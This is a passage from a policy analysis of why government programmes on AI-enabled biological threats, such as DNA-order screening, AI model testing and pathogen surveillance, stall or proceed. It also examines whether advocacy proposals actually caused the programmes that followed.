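| Change of administration | Old rule survived; its replacement was late but stricter | Renamed and redirected in 2025; most disruption came in 2026 | Entered the budget under Trump | Underlying strategy survived a change of party |
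| Doubt about the threat | Issued after new models alarmed officials | Less public testing as models improved | Also covers natural outbreaks | Announced after the same models appeared |

Split authority explains why proposals stall less well than its popularity suggests. The two American projects that sit mainly inside one agency, model testing and the radar, are the ones in difficulty, while the DNA policy was finished even though it needed many agencies. Split authority can partly explain the trouble with model testing, because other agencies took over the leading role on advanced models in 2026. It explains less about the radar, because CDC knows what it wants to build and is waiting for Congress.

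The budget calendar explains the radar's position much better, but it doesn't explain why CAISI, the testing office at NIST, stopped publishing in a year when it had money, or why a policy document missed the President's deadline by 15 months.

A proposal can have an owner and a price and still go unfunded. The Biden administration's 2021 pandemic plan had a price, but Congress did not fund it as a package. A government can also announce a programme without first naming an owner, as happened with the British lab. Ownership probably matters more at the next stage, when somebody has to hire staff and sign contracts.

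Changes of administration seem to damage offices more than plans. The DNA framework stayed in force after Trump revoked the order behind it, and the national biodefence strategy outlasted the people coordinating it. A plan can formally remain in place for years while fewer and fewer people work on it, which fits what the Livermore participants described.

Doubt about AI is the hardest explanation to test, because officials seldom write down that they were unconvinced. The dates offer some support for it, since both overdue policies and the British lab arrived after models with strong hacking abilities had alarmed governments in the spring of 2026. But CAISI's published biological testing went in the opposite direction over the same period. Doubt about AI also can't explain the radar's slow progress, because the radar would look for the next influenza too.

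The explanation that best fits the cases is that a rule needs a senior official who wants it finished, while a programme also needs an appropriation and can stall for lack of either. Four cases can only suggest this, especially since all of them got as far as an official policy, a budget line or a ministerial announcement. Most proposals never get that far, and they may fail for other reasons, including being bad ideas.

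### Is there a gap at all?

Calling these proposals stalled assumes that governments ought to have funded them. There are serious arguments against that assumption.

One explanation is that the defences already exist under other names, which is also what the dispute over how to count the health budget is about. Natural outbreaks are certain, whereas nobody is known to have caused an outbreak with AI. A government with limited money should therefore buy protection that works against both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks, and a shortage of programmes labelled "AI" scarcely matters.

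Nabi, the sharpest critic of this view, argues that an attacker could use AI to design a pathogen that evades stockpiled treatments, and that systems built to follow variants of known pathogens would miss an artificial sequence unlike any of them. Natural outbreaks also give a government no reason to invest in finding a culprit. He overstates the detection problem, because metagenomic sequencing could detect such a sequence, though analysts would still have to recognise it as dangerous. But he is right that general biodefence includes no testing of AI models, no checks on DNA orders and little work on attribution.

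So the objection considerably narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It also depends on general biodefence being in good condition. The health agencies' own estimates suggest it isn't, and GAO's work on state preparedness gives little assurance about what existing funding has achieved.

Another argument is that money is the wrong measure because rules are cheaper. The DNA policy may be the most important American biosecurity step of the past three years, and it needed no new appropriation. Stopping an attacker from getting the material is also far better than treating the victims.

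The case history supports much of this. In the United States, the screening rule has got further than any funded programme specific to AI and biology. But the rule depends on testing that has no identified funding, and it doesn't bind private buyers. Cheap rules only slightly reduce the need for detection and vaccines, because a state weapons programme could make its own DNA and purchasing rules don't affect natural viruses.

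Waiting may also be the right policy. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. The Livermore participants expected that making a usable weapon would remain too difficult for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, because an attacker must store, transport and deliver an agent as well as grow it. Buchanan and colleagues record one participant's view that only a few such groups have ever tried biological weapons and that only one succeeded, the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon in 1984. AI models also change every few months, so a government that committed itself in 2023 might have bought a defence against the wrong problem.

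This is a good argument for delaying purchases that only make sense if AI turns out to be very dangerous, but a weak one for delaying tests or anything that takes a long time to build. A government that waits for better evidence has to collect some, and CAISI has stopped publishing what it finds. Britain's radar took about three years, and its Weybridge centre will take about eight. If a test gave a government two years' warning of a serious threat, it could still write a rule in that time, but it could not build a laboratory.

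The Livermore group based its confidence largely on judgements about intent, which its own summary calls "poorly understood". The participants had no good explanation for the near-total absence of biological attacks. Despite doubts about bioterrorism, they still treated early detection as a central weakness because they were sure that more pandemics would come.

Lastly, the people who report shortfalls often gain from them, and a long enough list of recommendations will always produce a shortfall. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *About the commission* describes a privately funded body that has advocated its own recommendations since 2015. The commission would have less to do if the government adopted them all. The Livermore summary praises the national laboratories, one of which hosted the workshop. Agencies estimate their own needs, and companies that sell vaccines lobby for bigger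 vaccine budgets.

These interests are a reason to discount the adjectives and look for evidence from sources that don't share those interests. Appropriations acts are one such source, and they show how little Congress has added. GAO is another because it has no biodefence programme to promote, although its job is to find faults and it may notice failures more readily than successes. Its 2020 audit is particularly persuasive because the health department had reason to dispute the criticism but accepted all four recommendations. The Commission's count has no such outside confirmation, so its finding that 22 items had seen no action is safer evidence than its judgement that only three were complete.

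### Did the proposal cause the programme?

When a proposal is carried out, its advocates have an incentive to claim credit. The 2018 biodefence strategy is the best-documented example. The Commission lists it among the government's most notable responses to its work, under the third recommendation of its 2015 report. George (2023), the Commission's director, told Congress that the government had addressed many of its recommendations, including the one for a strategy.

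GAO reports that it had been calling for a strategy since March 2011, more than four years before the Commission did. Congress ordered one in a defence act that became law in December 2016, and the White House published it 21 months later. The law was the most direct cause of the strategy, because it required four departments to produce it. The Commission or GAO may have persuaded the legislators, or the 2014 Ebola epidemic may have influenced them more than either did. The order of events is consistent with all three explanations.

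Claims about what would have happened otherwise are weaker still. The Commission's 2021 report says in its preface that adopting its recommendations would have greatly helped to prevent COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic. A few pages later it says, more carefully, that "we will never know" what full implementation of the national strategy might have achieved in 2020.

It is also hard to tell whether proposals influenced the newer programmes. Mackelprang proposed outside assessment of DNA suppliers 17 months before the White House required certification, but officials had been considering independent audits since 2024. The origin of the British lab is equally unclear. Grimm's costed plan for CDC's radar came too late to have started the project, though it may have affected later requests.

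Better evidence would have to come from inside the process. Several kinds of record would help:

- Successive drafts of a policy, with dates, would show whether a provision appeared before or after an outside group suggested it.
- An agency's confidential submission to the White House budget office would show whether it already wanted the money. CDC's submission for fiscal 2027 could settle this for the extra $45 million.
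- Officials' replies to public comments would show which arguments they accepted. OSTP received comments on DNA screening in 2025 from at least two groups that later got part of what they had asked for.
- Meeting records and the business case for the British lab would show who first suggested combining public money with company credits.
- An unusual number or phrase that turned up in both a proposal and a law would be good evidence of borrowing. A general idea such as "more surveillance" would not.

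Governments keep most of these papers private, sometimes for good reason, since officials need to be able to discuss half-formed plans. But they are often reluctant to publish finished work too. In 2026 GAO recommended that the health department share key information from its risk reviews of pathogen research with Congress, researchers and the public. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. When American regulators issue a formal rule, they normally have to publish a response to the main comments they received. An agency that set up a new biodefence programme could voluntarily do the same, listing the outside proposals it considered and why it used or rejected each one.
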